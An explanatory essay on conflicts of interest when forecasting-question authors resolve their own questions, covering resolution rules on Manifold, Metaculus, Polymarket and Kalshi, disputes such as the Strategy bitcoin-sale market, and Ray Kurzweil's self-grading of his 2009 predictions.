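# Conflicts of interest when question authors resolve their own forecasting questions

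## How a forecasting question is written, resolved and scored

A forecasting question is about something that has not happened yet. It is worded precisely enough for people to put a probability on each possible answer and for somebody to rule later on which answer was right. Researchers, companies, governments and hobbyists use such questions to pool predictions and to learn who predicts well. The better-known platforms include Metaculus, which collects probabilities from its users and scores them, Manifold, which runs betting markets in a play currency called mana, and Polymarket and Kalshi, which run markets in real money. The track records, prices and payouts on all of them depend on rulings about what happened. A conflict of interest arises when whoever makes the ruling stands to gain from one of the answers.

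### From draft to forecast

Suppose the Mill Lane bridge in a small town closed for repairs last winter, and Ruth, who lives nearby, writes the question "Will the Mill Lane bridge reopen to cars before 1 July?" She is the question author, which Manifold calls the market's creator. Under the headline she adds resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as each outcome. The question resolves YES if the county roads department announces on its website, by the end of 30 June, that the bridge has reopened to cars, and NO otherwise.

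Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise authors to leave little room for discretion, name an authoritative source, and provide a fallback in case that source stops publishing. They also recommend a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock: a clairvoyant should be able to say definitively whether the question's criteria came true. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test. Ruth's question nearly passes, since it has a source and a deadline, but she has not said whether one open lane would count. Her headline can't settle that, because the criteria determine how the question resolves. For the same reason, Polymarket's *Resolution*, the site's page of settlement rules, tells traders to read a market's rules before betting.

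A question has an open date, when forecasting starts; a close date, when it stops; and a resolution date, when the author expects to have an answer. Changing the wording after the open date can help some forecasters and hurt others, so Metaculus strongly discourages it. Platforms do allow clarifications, which add to or interpret the criteria after the question has opened. Metaculus administrators are most willing to issue one when a question is new. Polymarket labels its clarifications "Additional context" and doesn't allow them to change the fundamental intent of the question. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* makes creators responsible for clarifying their questions. In May a reader asks Ruth about the single lane, and she doesn't reply.

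On Metaculus, forecasters state a probability, which they can revise until the question closes, and the site combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. On a market, they buy shares. A YES share pays 1 (one mana on Manifold, one dollar on Polymarket and Kalshi) if the resolver records YES and nothing if the resolver records NO, so its price works as a rough probability. If YES shares cost 0.60 and a trader believes the true chance is 0.70, each share brings an expected profit, by that estimate, of 0.70 × 1 − 0.60 = 0.10, and buying by traders who agree pushes the price up. Suppose one of them buys 300 YES shares on Ruth's question, which become the trader's position, for 180 (ignoring the way a large order moves the price).

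### Recording the outcome

On 28 June the county opens one lane of the bridge under temporary traffic lights, and the roads department posts a notice titled "Partial reopening". Forecasting ends on the close date, but closing doesn't determine the outcome. On Manifold it only halts trading, and the creator can reopen the market. A person or body, called the resolver, still has to officially record an outcome, a step called resolution.

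A resolver can choose outcomes other than YES and NO. Metaculus administrators record "Ambiguous" when they cannot establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. Metaculus scores neither kind of question. Ruth's bridge question looks more like one to annul, since nobody doubts which lane is open. Manifold's equivalent of annulment is N/A, which returns everyone's mana. Only moderators and staff may use it, but a creator with a good reason can resolve to a percentage instead. Polymarket has a rare 50-50 outcome that pays half a dollar on every share, and Kalshi can pay each side the last traded price.

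Annulling a question or resolving it at 50 per cent can also favour one side. The trader who paid 180 for 300 YES shares receives 300 if the question resolves YES, 180 if it is annulled, 150 if it resolves at 50 per cent, and nothing if it resolves NO. Someone who paid 120 for 300 NO shares would receive 300 on a NO but only the original 120 after an annulment. So a resolver who holds YES shares and would be embarrassed to record a false YES may still be able to recover a losing stake by getting the question annulled.

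Where no money changes hands, the reward is a score. A common one is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the recorded outcome *o*, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0:

(*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the resolver records YES, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the resolver records NO. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. A track record is the average over many questions. (Metaculus ranks its users with baseline and peer scores of its own, which also take the recorded outcome as the truth.)

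Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. If the chance of a recorded YES is *q*, then a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = *q*. But *q* is the chance that the resolver records YES, which may differ from the chance that the event happens. Suppose that in May the chances were 0.6 for a full reopening, 0.2 for a single lane and 0.2 for no reopening. If forecasters expect Ruth to count a single lane, their best forecast is 0.8. If they expect her to reject it, their best forecast is 0.6. They therefore have to predict Ruth's decision as well as what happens to the bridge, and so do traders when they price a share.

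### Five roles

Ruth's question involves five roles. The author writes the question, and the resolver decides the outcome. Forecasters predict or bet. The operator runs the site, keeps the scores or holds the money, and sets the rules for everyone else. An appeal body, where one exists, hears disputes, which are formal challenges to a proposed resolution. Venues allocate these roles differently and often revise their rules, so the table is based on their documentation from 2025 and 2026.

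| Venue | Author | Resolver | Forecasters | Operator | Appeal body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Any user | The same user | Users betting mana | Manifold | Moderators, in exceptional cases |
| Metaculus | Staff, or a user whose draft passes review | Administrators, or a named Resolution Council | Users stating probabilities | Metaculus | The administrators again |
| Polymarket (international site) | Polymarket's markets team | Anyone whose proposed outcome goes unchallenged | Traders | Polymarket | Holders of a crypto token, by vote |
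| Kalshi | Kalshi's markets team | Kalshi's markets team | Traders | Kalshi | None that a trader can invoke |
| Research tournament (typical) | Organisers | Organisers or host platform | Recruits or volunteers, often for prizes | Organisers or host platform | Whatever the organisers provide |

The last row is a generalisation, since research tournaments don't share a rulebook. Metaculus hosts tournaments, often in partnership with a nonprofit or government agency, and awards cash to the most accurate forecasters. Its own administrators decide how the questions resolve.

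Metaculus goes furthest in preventing authors from resolving their own questions. Its guidelines forbid questions that give the author, or any other community member, the power to resolve them, and its moderators generally reject questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The exception is private questions, which authors may resolve themselves at any time. These don't count toward Metaculus's rankings, so authors can't improve their rank by cheating on them.

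Kalshi fills three of the five roles itself. Its *Market FAQs* invite users to suggest markets, but the company's markets team decides what to list and later finalises the result. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the company works from the contract's own rules and from a source named in the contract, such as a sports league or a statistics office. These limits narrow the discretion involved, but what remains still belongs to Kalshi. The Massachusetts attorney general made this point in a complaint quoted in Shepstone (2026), *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*: Kalshi "writes the rules for the contract, determines the basis for settlement".

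Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook provides a limited check, an Outcome Review Committee of three, at least two of them public directors (board members without significant business ties to the company). The committee's rulings are final, but only Kalshi can start a review, and in April 2026 Shepstone still found no independent appeal for traders. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that a March 2026 amendment expanded the committee's remit, letting it set a fair settlement value, if needed, when the person at the centre of a contract dies.

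On Polymarket's international site, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else then has two hours to challenge it with a bond of the same size. A second challenge sends the decision to the token vote. On the US site, Shepstone reports, Polymarket's own markets team decides the outcome, so the same question can have different resolvers on the two sites.

### What the resolver stands to gain

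Now suppose that Ruth, who resolves the question, also holds the 300 YES shares. Manifold permits this. On the evening of 30 June, she is 300 mana better off if she resolves it YES than if she resolves it NO, regardless of what she paid for the shares.

A published forecast would give her a stake even if she owned no shares. If she gave the event a probability of *p*, her Brier score would be higher after a ruling of "no" than after a ruling of "yes" by *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − 1. At 0.5 the difference is zero, so her forecast gives her no reason to prefer either ruling. At 0.8 it is 0.60, so one doubtful ruling would move her average over 100 questions by 0.006. That can matter because good forecasters often finish close together. On questions that resolved in 2021, for example, Metaculus gives a Brier score of 0.107 for its weighted model of user forecasts and 0.108 for the plain community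 median. Other stakes are harder to quantify, such as a company's wish to see its product do well or an organiser's hope that a favoured method wins.

A conflict of interest exists as soon as the same person has a stake in a question and the authority to resolve it. The conflict doesn't necessarily change the record, since Ruth may well rule against her own shares. If it does, it can do so in several ways, which require different evidence and remedies.

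One is deliberate fraud, in which the resolver records an outcome that she knows the criteria do not support. Had the bridge stayed shut all summer, a YES from Ruth would be fraud, and anyone could show it from the county's website. It is much harder to tell before the ruling whether a resolver intends fraud. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* recounts how a newcomer to Manifold placed growing bets on YES in his own first market. Some users suspected that he had inside information, while others feared that he would buy up shares and then record YES whatever happened. The betting pattern was consistent with both suspicions, and Manifold's staff promised to correct any false resolution.

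Fraud by a resolver also differs from tampering with the event. In August 2026, Kalshi announced a permanent suspension and a $71,356 penalty for the former congressman George Santos (*Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action*, 2026). Its compliance department had found reasonable cause to believe that he traded on his own attendance at the State of the Union address and made misleading statements to move the price. An honest resolver could not have prevented the alleged misconduct.

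Motivated reading doesn't require dishonesty. Ruth can argue for YES because one lane is open, cars are crossing, and the notice contains the word "reopening". With 300 YES shares, she may sincerely find that argument stronger than she would have without them. A single ruling like this is weak evidence of bias, because a disinterested person could have made the same one. Detecting bias requires checking, over many rulings, whether a resolver's close calls favour her own side more often than disinterested people's calls do. Under Manifold's moderator guide, which reflects this difficulty, moderators are to correct a blatant misresolution, meaning an outcome that everyone agrees the criteria do not support, but leave a defensible reading alone even when the defence is poor. A creator who profits heavily from an ambiguous ruling gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless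 the fraud is very obvious.

An author can also profit while recording every outcome correctly, by choosing questions she expects to win. If Ruth's brother-in-law runs the repair crew, she can write a question about the repair because she already has a good idea of the answer. In a scored contest, an author can gain the same advantage by picking easy questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, one whose stated probabilities match how often the outcomes come true, has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. That is 0.0475 on questions where the right forecast is 0.95, and 0.24 on questions where it is 0.6. Two equally good forecasters can therefore have average scores that differ by a factor of about five because one of them chose the questions.

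An independent resolver would have caught the false YES and might have read the single lane differently, but would not reduce this advantage. Restricting who may bet and which questions count does help. Kalshi bars traders who have inside information about an event or influence over it. Manifold excludes from its competitive leagues any market that could only resolve one way, and most markets whose answer only the creator or close friends can know. A creator can keep a market of the second kind in the leagues by not betting on it, giving friends no inside advantage, and stating at the start what concrete evidence will settle it.

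## Ambiguous criteria and rules clarified after betting has begun

Ruth's criteria don't mention lanes, so she has to decide whether one open lane counts. A resolver with a stake in the outcome can use a gap like that without recording anything plainly false. Careful drafting closes some gaps, but others appear only when something happens that the author never considered.

### Where the discretion comes from

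Often the trouble is one undefined word. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, described a market that stalled in June 2026 over the word "permanent". The contract required a permanent peace deal, and negotiators had reached an interim agreement. (A dispute about the clothes of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, turned in the same way on the word "suit".)

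Defining the word helps, but the definition may need interpreting too. For a market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, Polymarket defined an invasion as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed the country and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Washington announced that it would "run the country", but later walked this back. These events were undisputed, but whether the offensive was *intended to establish control* depended on motives. The market resolved NO, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

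Sources can conflict as well. Kalshi's market on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience was due to resolve once a major news outlet published a figure. The *New York Times* published one within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi ruled that the first article had met the criteria, so traders who had bet on the later, correct figure lost.

A conflict of this kind can also develop slowly. Early in the pandemic, forecasters on a COVID-19 dashboard predicted how many cases would be "reported/estimated" by 31 March 2021. The difference between the two seemed unimportant at first, but limited testing then left reported counts far below estimated totals, and forecasters had to guess which number the organisers would use.

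Other events don't fit the criteria written for them. Traders wagered more than $115 million on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026. The Iran war began right at that deadline, and his death made the hour of an attack the main issue. Polymarket still hadn't paid either side as of 3 March, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026).

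A much smaller Manifold market from 2022 is a clearer example of how an unforeseen event affects traders. The discussion site LessWrong marks Petrov Day each September, in memory of a Soviet officer who judged a missile alarm to be false. That year the ceremony included a red button that could take down the site's front page, and traders bet on what percentage of the day would pass before somebody used it. Somebody used it a couple of hours into the day, when the market was trading at about 20 per cent. Anyone who saw that the page was down could apparently make a safe profit by betting the figure down to 10 per cent.

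The site's administrators then restored the page, because a bug had let unauthorised users press the button. The market stayed open, on the view that this press didn't count. The price rose to about 30 per cent and kept climbing, and traders who had bet on what they saw faced a loss. The creator eventually resolved the market to N/A, which undid the loss.

Like the forecasters on Ruth's question, those traders had to predict how a person would rule as well as what would happen. The same was true of Manifold's markets on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022. One creator promised to resolve YES if news outlets widely reported an attack with little doubt. In less clear cases, the creator would choose N/A or a percentage, such as 33 per cent if there was a two-in-three chance that somebody had staged the attacks to incriminate Russia. If serious money had been at stake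 in that market, professional traders would have had good reason to research the creator's sympathies in the war. Readers can't tell from the price alone how much it reflects the chance of an attack and how much it reflects the creator's expected ruling.

Manifold's staff disagreed about how much this mattered. One staff member defended letting creators resolve their own markets and wasn't convinced that the site needed redesigning around the problem. An engineer largely accepted the criticism, and thought that subjective rulings suit bets among friends on personal matters but work badly for a larger audience. The engineer suggested several remedies, including a reputation system for resolvers and a way for creators to hand the decision to someone more objective. However, criteria as detailed as Metaculus's take time to write and read, and many people would rather not ask a question at all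 than write them.

Detailed criteria can also miss the point of the question. Kalshi ran a market with the headline "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" Its rules defined broad-based relief and required it to come by law or executive order. In 2022 the Biden administration announced broad relief by a different legal route (the Supreme Court later struck the plan down), and traders who had bet on YES lost money because of a clause that most of them had overlooked. The rules left Kalshi little discretion, but the market no longer resolved according to the question in its headline.

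In a milder case on Metaculus, a question about a "Democratic majority" in the US Senate required 51 seats. The Democrats won 50 and controlled the chamber through the casting vote of the vice president, who holds no seat, so the criteria weren't met. In an earlier forecasting tournament, a question about violent confrontation between China and a neighbour in the South China Sea used a fatal clash as its test. The organisers wanted to measure Chinese aggression, but a Chinese fisherman's stabbing of a South Korean coast guard officer decided the question.

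### Letter against intent

David Manheim's *Systematizing Epistemics* uses accounting standards to discuss whether a resolver should follow a question's wording or its purpose. American standards use detailed rules meant to cover every case, while international standards rely more on general principles, such as good faith and consistency, and leave accountants to apply them. Question authors can similarly write out the details at the start, or state their aims and agree on a procedure for settling details later.

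Manheim gives two reasons for preferring rules: they make outcomes more predictable, and they help when people don't trust whoever will decide. But whoever writes the rules may have interests too. Detailed rules require people to trust the rule writer at the beginning instead of the decider at the end, and a failure at the beginning affects every case instead of one.

His principles try to combine the two approaches. Authors should write well-specified criteria, state the closing time and, where it would help, explain the question's purpose. They should avoid ambiguity, but when it arises anyway, the resolver should be guided by the question's intent. By default, a question is about what happened in the world, not what a source printed. So if the only source named in the criteria shuts down and recommends a successor, the resolver should use the successor. "The best published estimate" may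 be a more reliable criterion than a figure from one website, although someone then has to judge which estimate is best.

Manheim also warns against tortuous readings of ambiguous text. His example is the argument that "reported/estimated" puts "reported" first, so a reported number should take precedence if there is one. The question's purpose may be a good reason to prefer the estimate, because, as he observes, a question meant to forecast COVID-19 cases can end up forecasting how fast a country rolls out tests.

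The principles can still conflict. Manheim grants that unambiguous, automated criteria can minimize disputes, but they don't always match what the question was meant to track. A resolver with a stake in the answer could cite either the criteria or the question's intent.

Manheim observes that forecasters mostly want clear rules, while the people who use the forecasts want the answer to match the question's purpose. In the discussion below his essay, he argued that intent should decide between readings only when the wording is ambiguous. A critic replied that people disagree about what is clear, and mentioned a question that had seemed unambiguous to the critic and its author but not to another forecaster. The critic also doubted that flexible rulings could work beyond a small, like-minded group, and thought that uncertainty about resolution would do more harm than the occasional wrong answer.

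Manheim used a gun-control bill, H.R.2280, to show that precise wording can also mislead. "Will Democrats pass H.R.2280 and receive 51 votes in the Senate" is precise, but it would misleadingly resolve NO if Congress folded the bill into another one, or YES if the president vetoed it. Asking whether Congress will enact a bill *such as* H.R.2280, to limit or ban buying guns on someone else's behalf, is closer to what people want to know, but the resolver then has to decide which bills are similar enough.

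Following the letter of the question gives a resolver with a stake in it less room to favour her own side. Anyone can compare Ruth's ruling with her published text, but only Ruth knows what she meant by "reopen", and after 28 June her position gives her a reason to remember it one way. Manheim's compromise doesn't fully solve this, because a resolver who wants to consult her own intent can simply declare the wording ambiguous. Strict readings produce bad outcomes too, as the student-debt market showed. But if the resolver had no part in writing the rules, there is no particular reason for those outcomes to favour her side, whereas errors made in the name of intent can match her position.

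That advantage shrinks when the author and the resolver are the same person. An author who knows about an odd clause can bet on it while everyone else reads only the headline, and then resolve the question by its exact wording. Resolving by intent is much safer when the author has to write that intent down before betting starts. If Ruth had added "I'm asking because I need to drive to work", one lane would have been enough, whatever position she held.

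Outside judges also help. The forecasting contest that used the Senate question promised to consult at least three independent people in contested cases, none of whom would know the organisers' hypotheses or the participants' identities. Consulting them did not change the answer, but it meant that nobody could attribute the answer to the organisers' preferences.

### Clarification as a second route

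An author can also influence the outcome before anyone resolves the question, by publishing a clarification. Take the chances for Ruth's bridge in May, 0.6 for a full reopening and 0.2 for a single lane. If *r* is the probability that she will count a single lane, the fair price of a YES share is

0.6 + 0.2*r*

When *r* is one half, the share costs 0.70. If Ruth then answers the reader who asked about the lane, the price moves to 0.80 or 0.60, and anyone who knew her answer an hour early could make 0.10 a share.

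Suppose instead that Ruth says nothing until the county has opened one lane and nobody expects the other before the deadline. The fair price is now *r*, or 0.50, and the same answer moves it to 1 or 0. Knowing the answer in advance is now worth 0.50 a share, or 150 mana on 300 shares, compared with 30 mana in May. Ruth also knows which answer would profit her, whereas in May she could only guess whether the point would ever matter. She can profit without recording a false outcome or waiting for the resolution, because she can sell her shares as soon as the price has moved.

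Honest clarifications also give some traders an edge. One Manifold trader described betting on a guess about the creator's views, asking the creator in the comments, and betting again when the reply arrived. The site notified whoever had asked, so the trader often saw the answer first.

In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) used public blockchain records to reconstruct the history of 185,550 questions on Polymarket, where people bet real money, up to the end of November 2025. Anyone can attach an update to a Polymarket question, so he separated out those from the question's creator, which are the ones traders are told to consider. He found 1,549 of these "creator-authoritative" clarifications. They affected 1,350 questions, or about 0.7 per cent of the total.

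He then identified when each clarification came in the settlement process. Polymarket's international markets rely on an oracle, a system that reports real-world outcomes to a blockchain so that bets can be paid. Each market sends the oracle a request for an answer, and somebody proposes one. The first challenge to a proposed answer usually cancels the request and creates a new one. Because a question can have several requests, the 1,549 clarifications form 1,711 pairs of a clarification and a request. In 1,426 of these pairs, or 83 per cent, the clarification came after the request was created and before anyone had proposed a first answer.

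That figure does not show that authors rewrote rules at the last moment. Newer Polymarket markets create their request when they are set up, and the median wait from then until the first proposal ranged from about two days to nearly nine, depending on the version of the software. This window covers most of the time in which people bet, so most clarifications would fall inside it even if all of them were innocent replies to traders' questions on the first morning.

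Nechepurenko also couldn't tell when the outside evidence appeared, or when a question became answerable under its own rules, so a definition added on the first day counts the same as a note posted an hour after decisive news. The timing doesn't show which side a clarification favoured, or whether its author had a stake. Clarified questions aren't a random sample, since authors mostly clarify the ones that confuse people.

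The smaller categories are slightly more informative. Another 99 links fall between a cancelled request and the next proposed answer, a gap that typically lasts less than an hour. There were only 1,477 replacement requests, which makes about 7 links per 100 requests, compared with fewer than 1 per 100 in the much longer first window. Clarifications evidently cluster around disputes. A biased author would produce that pattern, but so would a conscientious one, because disputes reveal unclear rules. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to compare the direction of many clarifications with their authors' interests and with how disinterested readers understood the original text.

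### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, owns more than 800,000 bitcoins, and its chairman, Michael Saylor, had a reputation for never selling any. Polymarket ran a series of markets on whether the company would sell. According to the text reproduced by the data site Struct, each would resolve YES if MicroStrategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the date in the title. The primary source was information from the company and the blockchain, and a consensus of credible reporting could also be used.

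Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June in a filing to the US securities regulator. The cryptocurrency firm Galaxy (2026) reports that YES shares in Polymarket's market on whether Strategy would sell bitcoin by 31 May then jumped from 10 per cent to around 80, and that one trader bought about 700,000 of them at roughly 76 cents, believing the profit was certain. At 1 p.m. that day, Polymarket added a note that nothing had confirmed a sale within the market's time frame, and that confirmation "outside of the market's time frame does not qualify". YES fell below one cent within seconds.

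NO was then proposed twice, and traders challenged it both times, which sent the decision to holders of the token issued by UMA, the company behind the oracle. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) recorded YES at 12 cents during the dispute, so some traders still thought the voters might go against the note. But on 3 June, 98.6 per cent of the voting power went to NO, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

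The YES side relied on the wording. Under the rule, the outcome depended on whether the company sold by the deadline, the company was the primary source, and it had now dated the sale to May. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes another argument, from a trader who claimed to have lost $500,000. If confirmation had been due by 31 May, the trader argued, the market should have closed that night, yet Polymarket was still taking bets on 1 June.

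The NO side replied that there was no public evidence of a sale when the deadline passed, and that a market can't resolve on information that doesn't exist yet. There is a practical case for this, because companies can disclose a sale long after making it, and without a cut-off for evidence a market about a private act could stay uncertain for months.

YES had the better argument under the criteria as written, which set a deadline for selling but none for finding out about it. Galaxy agreed and called the note a retroactive rule change, but it disclosed that it held YES shares, so it wasn't neutral. The NO side's cut-off would have been a reasonable rule to publish at the start, but it was added after the filing, and it decided the market. That is hard to reconcile with Polymarket's policy that clarifications must not change a question's fundamental intent.

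The 98.6 per cent vote doesn't count for much against this reading, because it is good evidence that voters deferred to Polymarket but weak evidence that they would have read the original rule the same way. Polymarket's notes are officially guidance for voters to consider, but Galaxy says voters treat them as binding and have never overturned one. UMA also penalises voters who end up on the losing side, so anyone who expects the others to follow the note has a reason to follow it too.

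None of this shows that Polymarket had a stake in NO. Galaxy reports that leading YES holders accused the platform of waiting for the filing so that better-informed traders could sell to people reacting to the news. Whoever sold those 700,000 shares at 76 cents collected about $530,000 for shares that soon became worthless. But the accusers would need to show that some of the sellers knew the note was coming, and blockchain records don't identify the people behind the accounts.

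Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in a New York court on 3 July. They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, and want the $1 that each YES share would have paid if the market had resolved YES, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

According to Galaxy, the note came before anyone had proposed an answer. If this bitterly contested clarification had fallen within the period Nechepurenko studied, it would have been counted in his 83 per cent.

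### Whether Trump spoke to Xi

The other market's resolution depended on how much evidence was enough. Accrue's *Who will Trump talk to in March?* reproduces the rule for a group of markets on 19 people, including the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Each market would resolve YES if the person talked with Donald Trump between 1 and 31 March 2026, in person or by phone or video call. The source would be "a consensus of credible reporting".

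About two weeks into the Iran war, a reporter asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the conflict, and he replied, "I have." The war had started on 28 February, so if the two did discuss it, they almost certainly did so in March.

The price moved most on the evening of 29 March, when it climbed to 96.5 per cent without any new report of a call. According to *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), the apparent cause was that a UMA voter with roughly 10 per cent of the vote had announced support for YES on Discord, the chat service where voters debate. At the end of the month, Polymarket said there was "not a consensus of credible reporting" that the two men had spoken in March. Dozens of voters switched sides, the odds flipped, and the market, with about $12 million in bets, resolved NO.

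The case for YES was that one of the two leaders who would have been on the call said it took place, and that the definition was broad enough to cover any conversation. But Chinese state media, which frequently reports calls between the leaders, never confirmed this one, which supported NO. The rule also required a consensus, and one man's remark may not amount to a consensus, however widely the press repeats it.

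NO is easier to defend here than in the Strategy market, because the reporting requirement was in the rule from the start. Polymarket's statement applied that requirement to the evidence, which is a resolver's job, while the people with formal authority were still deciding. Advance knowledge of the statement would have been extremely valuable, because a NO share that cost about 3.5 cents at the peak later paid a dollar. Devor found that two of the voters held bets on NO, but he doesn't report that anyone traded on early knowledge of the statement.

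Polymarket's guidance can also come too late to affect the vote. In March 2025, voters were deciding whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. Astral Codex Ten describes a group of YES holders who pushed their case while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended NO with two minutes of voting left. That was too late for voters to change their votes, so Polymarket's representatives switched their recommendation to YES, and the final tally was 99 per cent for YES. Polymarket can more easily keep a record of never being overturned if it can change its guidance to match the vote.

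After the Strategy dispute, Galaxy proposed that platforms lock a market's criteria when they list it, state whether it resolves on the event itself or on confirmation of the event, and forbid later notes from changing that standard. Stating the standard would have settled the Strategy question before anyone bet. It would have helped less in the Trump–Xi market, where the rule already mentioned reporting and the argument was about how much reporting counted as a consensus. No author can list every case in advance, and language models can't reliably predict from a market's rules whether it will be disputed.

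Banning late clarifications wouldn't remove the resolver's discretion. The resolver would make the same choice at resolution, and traders would get no warning. A narrower safeguard would treat any clarification issued after relevant evidence has appeared as a ruling, and bar anyone with a position from writing it. The platform would then have to record when that evidence appeared, which Nechepurenko couldn't establish for any of his 185,550 questions.

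## Forecasters who grade their own predictions

In the simplest kind of self-resolution, someone publishes predictions without using a market or platform, and later announces how many came true. That person is the author, forecaster and resolver, and usually has a reputation at stake. Outsiders can check the announced score by grading the same predictions themselves. They rarely do, but they did for Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who writes about the future of technology.

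### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil twice graded the predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Early in 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of them looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. The science journalist John Rennie reported this tally in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). By October Kurzweil was counting 147 predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he marked 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and gave reasons for individual verdicts.

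Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, then had other readers assess the chapter. He split it into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers from LessWrong and a futurology forum on Reddit. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". They made 531 assessments in all. One volunteer rated every statement, and the least active rated ten. A second group, on a site called Youtopia that rewarded volunteer work with points, rated 171 of the statements. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) compares both groups' results with Kurzweil's own.

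| Grader | Items | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |

("Right" includes "essentially correct" for Kurzweil and "weakly true" for the volunteers. "Wrong" includes "weakly false".)

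Kurzweil counted some late predictions as correct, but this explains little of the gap between his grades and those of Armstrong's assessors. Without the 12 predictions he graded "essentially correct", his score would still be 78 per cent. Armstrong made a similar allowance by telling his assessors to count anything that had come true by 2011.

The two sides also divided the text differently, but this can't explain the gap either. If four statements depend on one another and the first is false, one grader might count four failures and a more forgiving grader only one. The nine volunteers gave a flat "false" in 32 per cent of their assessments, which would be about 55 of the 172 statements. If Kurzweil's 147 items were the same statements with some joined together, the joining could have hidden at most 25 false ones. That would still leave about 30 or more, compared with the three he admitted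 to.

The outside scores aren't neutral, because Armstrong's instructions to assessors, published in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, were harsh in some ways and generous in others. Assessors were to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, and to count a prediction only if somebody who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. The generous rules included the two extra years and a ban on marking down trivial statements. So "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" could earn a full point, even though the prediction next to it, about intelligent highways, had failed.

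The outsiders also disagreed with one another. The Youtopia group worked from nearly the same instructions, but its figure was 12 points lower. Its members could choose which statements to rate and could see earlier ratings, so its assessment is the weaker one. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong had graded ten predictions himself and found five true to some extent. A reader graded the same ten and put the figure at 10 to 20 per cent. Armstrong had given credit when most of a prediction held, while the reader required every part to hold. Armstrong replied that he had thought he was being too strict.

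Even so, Kurzweil's second score is 44 points above the more favourable of the two panels, nearly four times the gap between the panels. That is good evidence that he graded far more leniently than other people did, but weaker evidence about why. Armstrong noticed that Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour, and thought this could be deliberate twisting, hindsight bias, or a difference between what Kurzweil had meant and what he wrote. Another reader added that Kurzweil might overestimate how widespread technologies are, that the volunteers might not know how widespread they had become, and that LessWrong's users would naturally read him less charitably than he read himself.

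Some of these explanations can be tested. The same reader proposed showing assessors Kurzweil's arguments and measuring how far their ratings moved. Someone else suggested giving a second group reversed versions of the predictions ("Technology X will *not* be ubiquitous"). If the shares agreeing with each version added up to well over 100 per cent, the wording would be vague enough for people to accept whichever version they saw.

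### A generous and a strict reading

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this prediction correct. He argued that phones and music players are computers and that people carry them in their pockets or clip them to their sleeves. One of his examples was a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also pointed out that "commonly" doesn't mean all computers would be like this.

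A strict reader would object that putting a phone in a pocket doesn't embed it in the jacket, but Rennie made a better objection to a similar claim. In 2005 Kurzweil had told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Rennie observed that if smartphones and tablets count as disappearance, computers had largely disappeared by the time of the talk, because pocket devices of that kind were already popular. A forecaster deserves no credit for a prediction under an interpretation that makes it already true when it was made.

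Another sign of leniency is a term that changes meaning from one item to the next. Kurzweil marked "Individuals primarily use portable computers" correct, mainly because laptops were outselling desktops. He also marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct, but there he counted music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. Laptops have keyboards, so the second prediction would have failed if he had counted only laptops. Either definition is defensible by itself, and Kurzweil could say that the passage around the second prediction describes devices that make phone calls and give directions. But a disinterested grader would have had no reason to choose the definition that suited each item.

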